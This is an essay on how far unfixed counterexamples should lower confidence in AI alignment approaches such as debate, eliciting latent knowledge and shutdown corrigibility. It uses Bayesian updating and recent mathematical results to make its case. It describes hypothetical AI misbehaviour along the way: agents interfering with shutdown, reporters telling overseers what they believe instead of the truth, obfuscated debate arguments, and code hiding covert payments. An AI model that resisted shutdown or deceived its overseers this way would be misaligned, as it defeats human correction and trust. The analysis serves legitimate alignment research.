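# When an Unfixed Counterexample Counts Against an Approach to AI Alignment

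## What does a counterexample to an alignment approach count against?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of it deals with systems more capable than the people who oversee them, and a method that works on today's models may fail on those systems. So researchers do much of the work on paper. One person proposes a method, and another looks for a case in which it would fail. Some of these counterexamples have remained unfixed for years, and researchers disagree about what that shows. The idea behind the method may be false, but a fix may also just be hard to find, or few people may have looked for one.

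An *alignment approach* is a proposed way of getting AI systems to do what people intend, together with the claims that must be true for it to work. Some of those claims are more fundamental than others. Debate, for instance, is a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. When Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested it with human debaters in *Debate update*, they found that a dishonest debater could keep a debate going indefinitely by repeating the same question. They then made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. How debaters choose the next question is an implementation detail, so getting it wrong the first time counts little against debate as an approach.

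Other claims belong to a family of methods. Many versions of debate break a question into smaller ones and have the judge settle only the last of them. A flaw in how questions are broken up would hurt all of these versions, but not a debate in which two systems simply talk. A *core assumption* is a more basic claim, one that an approach cannot give up without becoming a different approach. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) described what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging the company that runs it. They had one debate protocol in mind but expected the argument to apply to others, so the protocol could be replaced. However, the argument depends on the assumption that debaters cannot win with an obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can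 find with reasonable effort.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on alignment theory, states its core assumptions openly. Its current plan is to find explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour and use them to predict how the network will act in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) rests the plan on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and the second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour by training. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. An earlier summary, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), distinguishes subproblems that must all be solved from those where solving any one is enough. An assumption that supports only one of several possible routes can fail without doing much harm to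 the overall plan.

A *counterexample* is a described or observed case in which a proposal meets its own conditions but still gives the bad result its designers wanted to prevent. A debate that goes wrong because the judge did not read it is not a counterexample, since the proposal's conditions were not met. A counterexample can be a theorem about a toy model, a story about a possible AI system, or an experimental result. A *fix* is a change to a proposal that is meant to deal with a counterexample.

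### Four things a counterexample may refute

Suppose a firm has an AI model write its payroll software. Nobody at the firm can follow all of the code, and the managers worry that the model may slip in something harmful, such as a payment to an outside account. Their approach is to check each finished program and use only those that pass. The core assumption is that checking a finished program can reveal whether it is sound or harmful.

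At first the firm runs every program on the same 200 sample payslips. A critic points out that a program could store the 200 right answers and give any output at all for other payslips. This refutes the proposal to reuse the same sample, but it doesn't count against the firm's approach, because the firm fixes the problem by drawing fresh payslips for each check.

The critic comes back with a program that works perfectly until someone enters one particular 40-digit reference number, and then it empties the account. Testing the program on fresh payslips won't help, even with a million of them, because the chance of drawing that number is practically zero. The critic has now refuted every proposal that judges a program by running it on samples, but the firm can still read the code.

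So the firm reads the code, and the critic describes a program so scrambled that nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can learn more from its text than from running it. Most cryptographers believe that such scrambling is possible, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher. If they are right, no feasible check on finished programs can stop every harmful program and also let every sound one through. This counterexample would refute the claim that a solution exists under a given standard, and the result depends heavily on that standard. If the firm may reject any program it cannot read, it loses some sound programs but the difficulty goes away. It could also watch the model write the program, but that is a different approach from checking finished programs. ARC faces the same obstacle with neural networks, whose finished weights might in the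 worst case be just as unreadable, so it plans to watch the training process.

This does not settle whether the managers should go on checking. Their model may never write a scrambled program, and with payslips and a careful reader they may catch nearly all the harm it does. To refute the claim that the approach will help in practice, the critic needs facts about this model, such as an audit finding that 30 of 1,000 accepted programs hid a payment. This practical claim is fairly independent of the others, because a check can be worth having even if no perfect check exists, and one that is perfect in theory may be impractical to run.

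### The builder-breaker procedure and the worst-case standard

The firm and its critic were playing a version of a game that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out as ARC's research method. The paper is about how to train a model to report what it knows about the world even where people cannot check, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" describes a test case, which is a possible situation, including any details of the model's inner workings that affect the outcome. The builder says what a well-behaved model would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a badly behaved model that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then press for more detail, hoping to show that the situation contradicts itself or that the training would produce the good model after all. The breaker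 has to find another case if this works, and the builder has to find another strategy if it doesn't.

The breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies. The builder fills in details only when that proves difficult, and those details give the breaker more to attack. One counterexample from this literature may therefore rule out dozens of possible methods, so the number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how many ideas have failed. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the game would end either with a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing, or with a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and weakens their intuition that the problem ought to be solvable. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post on the method, treats the game as cooperative because both players want a strategy that works.

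Counterexamples can also fail. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes one in which an AI system predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, with no explicit link to the concepts people use. This scenario turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. Christiano then replaced the atomic simulation with a model that was merely lower-level or stranger than the human one, and the original difficulty came back.

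ARC counts even very unlikely cases, though the game doesn't require players to do so. It applies a *worst-case standard*, under which a proposal fails if any plausible case breaks it, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues write that if a model might happen to work in the way the breaker describes, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail."

Their main reason is that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may break down soon after the systems become able to, with little warning and too little time to invent another. A method that works whatever the models turn out to be like would remove that worry. Another reason, which *My research methodology* puts first, is convenience. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, and an algorithm that must work everywhere must also work in toy cases,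 where people can reason quickly. Researchers can therefore reject many ideas without building them.

ARC acknowledges that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. In the 2021 post, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster.

Whether a counterexample counts against an approach depends heavily on what "plausible" means. In a comment under that post, a reader ranked the standards a developer might adopt. The laxest developer accepts a scheme on the strength of a story about how it works, and a more careful one looks for failures but accepts the scheme unless failure is the most likely outcome. Christiano's standard rejects the scheme if any plausible failure remains, and a stricter one would reject it for any failure that is logically and physically possible.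 Christiano replied that the last two are not very different and that nobody needs to draw the line firmly. That seems right for running a research programme, but it is less satisfactory for judging an approach by its unfixed counterexamples, because the same case can be fatal or irrelevant depending on where the line falls. How often such cases arise in trained systems is a separate empirical question.

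### One failure and a run of failures

When a proposal fails, the fault may lie in any of the claims it depends on, not just the core assumption. The worst-case standard makes a failure even weaker evidence against that assumption. ARC expects the standard to eliminate most algorithms on paper, so we would expect roughly the same result whether the assumption were true or false. An early failure may also come from a detail that can be fixed, which is a poor reason to reject the whole approach. In their work on debate, Barnes and Christiano found rule changes to fix at least half a dozen problems, including evasive debaters and debaters who changed the meaning of their words halfway through, before they reached one they could not solve.

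Repeated failures can be more informative than a single one, provided that the fixes differ and the same obstacle keeps returning. Adding payslips, drawing fresh ones and using a million all fail against the 40-digit number for the same reason, and that reason is what counts against sampling. In *My research methodology*, when Christiano can't think of a new algorithm, he deliberately tries to combine the separate failure stories into a single account of why alignment could be impossible, which he regards as a second kind of victory. But the same post also allows someone who is stuck to add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. This can be reasonable, but it means that a counterexample may be dropped without anyone having fixed the proposal.

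Some researchers have said in advance what repeated failure would mean to them. In *Corrigibility*, a paper on agents that cooperate with attempts to correct them, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) held that failure to produce such agents seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology." They thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix one of their own counterexamples, but that another looked trickier because it seemed to come from the central idea of the technique. At ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of one step in its plan, converting structure in a network's weights into usable advice. It warns that "continued failure" to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag." Failure on toy examples is a sensible warning sign because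 messy data or a shortage of computing power can't explain it, so it casts doubt on the idea itself sooner.

However, a short search can produce a long list of failures. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to every strategy in their own report, but still saw little reason to think they were stuck, because even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly tried. Ten failed attempts by a small team that shares one view of the problem are weaker evidence against an approach than ten by people who disagree about the problem.

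### Three unfixed counterexamples

The ELK counterexample, from December 2021, is that a model trained to answer questions about what it knows may become a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would believe. This casts doubt on the assumption that some practical training strategy will produce a direct translator, which states the model's own knowledge in human terms, whatever form that knowledge takes.

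Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after debaters defending wrong answers to physics questions had made long arguments whose flaws neither side could find. The problem casts doubt on the assumption that debaters with limited computing power can find the weak point in an argument too large for the judge to check.

The oldest of the three, from 2015, concerns the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Utility indifference is a correction to the agent's goals that should make it expect equal value whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues showed that an agent with this correction can still have reasons to interfere with the button. This casts doubt on the assumption that the right adjustment to its goals can make an agent that maximises expected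 value safe to shut down.

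## How far should years of failed fixes lower confidence in an assumption?

By December 2026 the ELK counterexample had gone unfixed for five years, the obfuscated arguments problem for six and the shutdown counterexamples for eleven. How much this should lower confidence in the assumptions involved depends mostly on how likely anyone was to find a fix in that time, which we can't judge from the number of years alone.

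### Updating on failed attempts

Let p be the probability, before anyone starts work, that a fix exists. Let q be the probability that one attempt finds the fix if there is one. Now suppose that n attempts fail, and that they are independent, meaning that if a fix exists, one attempt missing it does not make the next more likely to miss it. All n can fail because there is no fix, which had probability 1 − p, or because there is a fix and every attempt missed it, which had probability p(1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a fix exists after n failures is

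p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p].

Suppose the initial probability that a fix exists is p = 0.5, each year of work counts as one attempt, and q is the chance that an attempt finds a fix if one exists. If q is 25%, five failed years lower the probability that a fix exists from 50% to about 19%. If q is only 5%, they lower it to about 44%. Nobody has measured q for an alignment problem, so these values are only illustrations.

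| Chance of success per year (q) | After 5 failed years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| 1% | 49% | 47% | 45% |

A failed year lowers confidence more when success was more likely. One failed year at q = 0.25 lowers confidence to 43%, a bigger drop than twenty failed years at q = 0.01 would cause.

How confident someone should be after repeated failures also depends on how confident they were at the start. Each failure multiplies the odds of a fix by 1 − q, whatever they were before. After five failed years at q = 0.25, a supporter who began at 90% should be at 68%, and a critic who began at 20% should be at about 6%. They still disagree, even though both have updated correctly on the same record.

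People are also unsure about q, and failure should change their estimate of it. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that there is no fix, a 25% chance of an easy fix (q = 0.25) and a 25% chance of a hard one (q = 0.05). After five failed years, the chance of no fix has risen to 66%, the chance of an easy fix has fallen to 8%, and the chance of a hard fix is 26%, slightly above where it started. Five years of failure are therefore decent evidence against an easy fix but do very little to distinguish a hard fix from no fix. Even after twenty years, the chance of a hard fix is still about 15%. A supporter can accept the record of failure and still reasonably believe, at least for a while, that a fix exists but is hard to find.

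Both p and q depend on the standard a fix has to meet. ARC's worst-case standard requires a fix to survive every plausible case. Such a fix is less likely to exist, and harder to find, than one that works on most models. Failure to meet the strict standard is therefore weak evidence that nobody could meet the looser one.

### The hope function

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students about a similar problem, in which a tourist waits for a late bus. The tourist knows that 60% of routes are still running. If this one is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute intervals. The chance that it comes at all starts at 6/10 and falls to 5/9 after five minutes without a bus, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. At those same times, the chance that it comes in the *next* five minutes rises from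 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5.

One student saw this easily by imagining ten equally likely places for the bus, six of them intervals before midnight and four of them "never". Each interval that passes without a bus removes one of the six and leaves all four "never" places. In general, with m places to search and k of them already found empty, the long-run hope is p(m − k)/(m − kp) and the hope for the next place is p/(m − kp).

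With the constant-q formula, the long-run hope also falls, but so does the hope for the next attempt. At q = 0.25 and p = 0.5, the next year's chance of success starts at 12.5% and is under 5% after five failures. This happens because a researcher with constant q learns nothing about where else to look, whereas the tourist has a complete list of intervals and crosses them off. Alignment research seems to lie somewhere between the two. A good counterexample rules out a whole category of strategies, but nobody has a list of all the categories, so researchers can't tell how many remain.

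Of 61 students who answered numerical or directional versions of such problems, only 12 got the direction of both hopes right, and none produced a correct set of numbers. In about two thirds of the answers, one of the probabilities stayed fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suggest that people treat a probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about an assumption they have worked with for years.

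A researcher can be right to keep testing an assumption they think is probably false, though it would be wrong to rely on it in the meantime. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can fund several different projects, of which at most one will succeed. In this model, if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed.

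### Attempts that resemble one another

Research attempts are rarely independent. The Alignment Research Center's prize contest for ELK drew 197 proposals, and according to its *ELK prize results*, the organisers had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. If there was an even chance that a fix existed, and each of the 197 proposals had an independent 5% chance of finding it, their failure would lower the chance that one exists to about 0.004%. If they amount to eight distinct ideas with a 5% chance each, it would fall only to about 40%. Eight is just an example, but the gap comes entirely from how one counts the same failures. The right count depends on whether one proposal could have succeeded where another failed. Proposals that would all have worked in the same circumstances, and all fail to the same counterexample, are close to a single attempt.

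Calendar years can overstate effort even more, because people stop trying. If everyone gives up after two years, then five calendar years include only two attempts, and at q = 0.25 the probability of a fix should be 36%, not 19%.

Researchers can also spend years working in the wrong direction. About 80 years ago, Paul Erdős conjectured that grid-like arrangements of points in the plane give nearly the most pairs at equal distance. In 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that do much better. Mathematicians had last made progress on the problem more than 40 years earlier, according to Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности*, a Russian news report. It cites Samuel Mansfield of the University of Manchester, who attributes the result partly to mathematicians not having considered that Erdős might be wrong. Few geometers knew enough number theory to build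 the counterexample. Anyone who assumed that mathematicians had spent those 80 years trying to disprove the conjecture would have been far too confident in it.

### Theorems, reductions and barriers

Some results can provide much more evidence than another failed attempt. The strongest is an impossibility theorem, which takes p to zero for the exact statement it covers. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, shows how such a proof differs from a long search. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and nobody found a shorter one. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts. By June 2003 researchers had shown that any improvement would save at most 69 units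 out of 855,597. A partial result like this can be very useful because it limits how good an undiscovered answer could be.

An impossibility theorem applies only when its conditions hold. Bill Gasarch's post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses the ancient problem of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. People "knew" this was impossible long before they had a proof, or even an idea of what a proof would look like. They were right, but the theorem assumes an unmarked ruler, and any angle can be trisected if the ruler has two marks on it. The theorems about the shutdown problem also depend on conditions that a designer might give up.

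A reduction is weaker than a theorem. It shows that a fix would also solve another problem that researchers believe is hard. The fix is then no more likely to exist than a solution to that problem, so the argument is only as reliable as the belief that the problem is hard. Fortnow defended relying on such beliefs in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Complexity theorists lack the tools to prove most problems hard outright, so they rely on assumptions such as the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow conceded that these might be false but thought that nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

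That forecast held for about ten years. In October 2026 AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, and with it the strong version. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It states that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Estonian public broadcaster ERR reported in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that failed attempts to find a faster method had strengthened the belief, now shown to be false, that none existed. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to the Polish report *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* from Interia. The reductions in those papers remain valid, but they no longer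 give any reason to think the target problems are hard.

This should worry anyone who argues from hardness assumptions in alignment. Such arguments still have some value, since some of the assumptions will survive and Unique Games turned out to be true. But if the only evidence for an assumption is that people have failed to break it, a reduction only moves the original question to another field, though usually one where more people have tried to answer it.

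A barrier result shows why a whole family of methods must fail. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. Many proofs about computation still work if every program can use the same oracle, whichever oracle that is, and theorists say such proofs *relativize*. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ. A proof that relativizes would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle the question.

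In the 1990s Razborov and Rudich found a barrier for *natural proofs*. To show that a function needs a large circuit, researchers often look for a property that no function with a small circuit has. The proof is natural if this property is also easy to test and common among random functions. Such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but look random. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that no efficient test can do this. If that assumption holds, natural proofs can't show that NP problems need large circuits. Because the barrier depends on this assumption, it has the same weakness as a reduction.

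In the bus stop analogy, a barrier is like crossing off several intervals at once. If half the initial chance of a fix lay in the family of methods that the barrier rules out, p falls from 50% to 33%. However, earlier failures within that family should no longer count against methods outside it, because those attempts would have failed whether or not a fix existed elsewhere.

A statement can be true even when there is a barrier to proving it. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a new oracle under which some problems that quantum computers solve efficiently have no interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker checker. Without the oracle, every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently has such a proof, but the known argument for this doesn't relativize, meaning it doesn't carry over to every oracle.

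Linear programming is a case where the barrier covers the method that most people have been using. The task is to find the best values for some quantities under linear constraints, such as the amounts of each food in the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional requirement. The possible solutions form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. Researchers had long wanted a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of quantities and constraints but not on how many digits the data have. Much of the search was for a good rule for choosing the next edge.

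On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which stated that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners of a polytope. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners. Every rule for choosing edges would have failed, including rules nobody had thought of yet. But on the same day OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The years of failure with edge rules were evidence about those rules, but almost no evidence about whether such an algorithm existed.

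The same case shows that an impossibility result under a worst-case standard may matter little in practice. The smallest polyhedron in the disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real simplex programs also use tricks that the model of exact corners leaves out. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that one such trick, slightly perturbing the constraints, gives a simplex method that runs in polynomial time.

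### Is a problem that stays open probably impossible?

If long failure were a good sign of impossibility, most things people had sought for decades would turn out not to exist. We can test this on several cases from recent mathematics.

| What might have existed | Open since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A way to trisect any angle with ruler and compass | Antiquity | Impossible (1837) |
| A guarantee better than 1.5 times the shortest tour, for a common form of the travelling salesman problem | 1976 | Found (2020) |
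| Small algebraic circuits for the permanent | 1979 | Impossible (2026) |
| A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | 1979 | Found (2026) |
| A method for 3-SAT that beats exponential time | 1999 | Found (2026) |
| A polynomial limit on the path between corners of a polyhedron | 2010 | Impossible (2026) |

Three of the six existed. The sample is small and includes only settled questions, so it can't give a reliable rate, but it doesn't support the rule.

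The tour guarantee is probably the closest to an alignment problem. An algorithm from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. For 44 years nobody improved on that guarantee. Some researchers believed that nobody could, and some tried to prove it. In 2020 three researchers improved it by 1 part in 10^36, according to Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The sceptics were wrong, but the improvement was too small to matter to someone planning deliveries. Likewise, a counterexample could turn out to have a fix that leaves the approach about as useful as before.

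The permanent of a square grid of numbers has the same formula as the better-known determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it. Anthropic released a proof in November 2026. A prominent research programme had hoped to prove the conjecture through algebraic geometry, but the proof uses almost none, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Slow progress on the expected route was therefore a poor guide to whether the conjecture could be proved.

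*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) compares two Polymath projects that Kalai ran, which were open online collaborations among mathematicians. One tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, and the other worked on the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, about patterns in large collections of sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither project settled its problem. In 2026, AI disproved the Hirsch conjecture and proved the sunflower conjecture on the same day. According to Huiberts, opinion on the Hirsch conjecture had been divided, and most researchers in the field were unwilling to bet either way. They were right not to treat the failure to prove it as strong evidence that it was false.

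### What AI attempts change

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had given about 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of the problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of computing, by the standards of a ChatGPT Pro user. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

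Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough estimate of 9% for q. Some of the 372 are partial results. OpenAI published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

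A bigger difficulty is that an average hides how q varies between problems. Each problem may have had a 9% chance of being solved in a run, and then ten more runs would solve about 60% of those left. Or the model may reliably solve one problem in eleven and have no chance at the others, and then ten more runs would solve none. The first pass also removes the easier problems, so q for the rest is probably well below 9%. A single three-hour failure on an alignment problem would therefore be almost no evidence. Even at q = 0.09, it would lower 50% confidence only to about 48%.

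Mathematicians had failed for years to solve hundreds of the problems in the run, although a solution existed and a few hours of computing could find it, so the yearly human q for those problems must have been low. This is a reason to give less weight to human failures elsewhere, including failures to fix alignment counterexamples, which far fewer people have worked on.

It is much less clear how high q is now for a determined AI effort, and people have repeatedly guessed too low. In May 2026, after the result on Erdős's points, Gasarch suggested that such successes might be rare. OpenAI solved ten more problems in August and a Millennium Prize problem in September, and Gasarch admitted in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) that the suggestion "did not age well." The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. OpenAI's October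 release contained a weaker version of it, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

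P versus NP is still open, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, because the field has no good approach and too much remains to be done first. A commenter replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of research in months, and asks how anyone could be confident that humans would fail for hundreds of years. They disagree about q, the chance that a year's worth of research succeeds. If q is 0.1%, 300 years of failure lower confidence from 50% only to 43%, but if q is 5%, they lower it almost to zero. Faster research makes n larger, but more attempts help little if they all lack the same idea.

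How much failed AI attempts should lower confidence also depends on how much they differ from one another. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI start-up, argues in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used on Valiant's conjecture. If so, AI attempts add distinct ideas to the human ones. But AI systems may also duplicate each other's ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis on 16 October, and Interia reported that Anthropic's model found a nearly identical one the same day. Systems this similar are likely to fail in the same ways too, so a thousand failed runs may count as only a few independent attempts.

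Subject to these reservations, a failure that lasts months can now be as strong evidence as one that lasted decades used to be. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get bigger. In October 2026 AI lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch proposed, partly in jest, that if nobody improved on this for 23 or 35 days, 2.25 might well be optimal. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an improvement is possible. For 35 days of failure to lower that to 10%, researchers would need about a 6% chance each day of finding an improvement if one were possible, a rate that would have been absurd in 2025.

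What happened next points to a gap in the formula. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 *is* optimal for the standard kind of arithmetic circuit, which Gasarch had not even considered as a possibility. The formula assumes that if there is no fix, nothing happens. But a strong solver may also find impossibility proofs. Let r be the chance that one attempt finds such a proof when no fix exists. After n attempts that produce neither a fix nor a proof, the probability of a fix is

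p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)(1 − r)^n].

Years of failure count against the existence of a fix only to the extent that a fix would have been easier to find than a proof that none exists. If the yearly chance of finding a fix when one exists (q) equals the yearly chance of finding a proof when there is no fix (r), the probability that a fix exists stays at its starting value (p), however many years pass without either result. With p = 0.5, q = 0.25 and r = 0.1, five years without either result lower the probability to 29%, while the simpler formula, which ignores the chance of a proof, gives 19%.

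The shutdown problem and many debate protocols have mathematical versions, so an AI system could search for both fixes and impossibility proofs, and a computer could check the results. A search that found neither would tell us little. The worst-case version of ELK, however, depends on people judging whether a story about a possible AI system is plausible, which a proof checker can't do. An AI system could propose thousands of strategies, but someone would still have to try to break each one, and a strategy might survive only because that person missed a counterexample.

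## Why did every proposed way of eliciting latent knowledge meet a counterexample?

Most of the stories people have to judge in ELK are set in the SmartVault, a building that Christiano and colleagues invented for their 2021 report. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping burglars. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

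The core of this system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. A sequence that keeps burglars out may look good, but one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while someone carries off the real one would look just as good. The owner can't tell from the footage which kind of sequence it is, and the actions are too complicated to follow. More cameras might help, but ARC doubted they would be enough against a very capable system.

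However, the predictor must have accounted for the trick to forecast what the camera would show. In some sense, its internal calculations contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted to attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject any plan that ends in a theft, even without understanding how the theft works.

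ARC counts a failure as a counterexample only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete while the predictor uses the true answer to make its forecast. This avoids arguments about what a model really "knows".

### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can already answer. ARC imagined a weak AI operating the vault, so that people can follow what it does and easily spot any tampering. These people label what happened, and gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors) trains the reporter to match those labels. The hope is that the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI acts in ways nobody can follow.

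To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. The predictor fills in the nodes for the actions and the footage so far, works out how likely the possible values of the other nodes are, and uses these to predict the footage that comes next. If a burglar is going to cover the camera, some of the nodes between the inputs and the predicted footage reflect that. People have a Bayes net too, but its nodes needn't match the predictor's.

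The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, and people have a single node for the diamond, with values like "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of these places they are in. The human simulator ignores almost all of the predictor's nodes. It uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

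The predictor's net has a full state z, and people see only part of it, o. The translator answers T(z). The simulator answers H(o), where H is how people draw conclusions from what they see. The training labels are also H(o), because people wrote them. Wherever people are right, T(z) = H(o), so both reporters match every label and have zero loss.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
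|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The labels don't determine which reporter gradient descent finds, and mistakes in them favor the simulator. If people label a theft "safe", the simulator gives the same wrong answer and keeps its perfect score, while the translator answers correctly and scores lower. ARC mostly set such mistakes aside, because training could produce the simulator even with perfect labels.

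### Better labels and the ontology mismatch

Better labels would help if they covered cases that the human simulator gets wrong. One of ARC's ideas was to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator writes the labels because they know what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets the answer wrong, while the translator gets it right.

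But a better simulator can overcome this by applying human concepts more thoroughly than any person does and checking for all 100 weaknesses. It then misses the operator's trick only when the predictor missed it too, and in those cases the translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again have the same loss. Their answers differ later, when the AI exploits something that no person knows, such as an unfamiliar transistor effect that lets innocent-looking actions corrupt the camera's memory.

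A natural reply is to teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to speed up human science, through debate and similar methods, and assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work. Operators could then use everything they had learned to design and label harder cases.

Gradient descent may need far less computing power to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that takes only a little more computing power than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, the predictor may learn things that the better-informed people haven't had time to learn, and a reporter that simulates these people will still miss tampering that depends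 on those things.

This counterexample therefore depends on the resources available. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that ARC expected people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or AI help. The case is evidence against doing this with limited resources, but much weaker evidence about whether it could work with unlimited resources.

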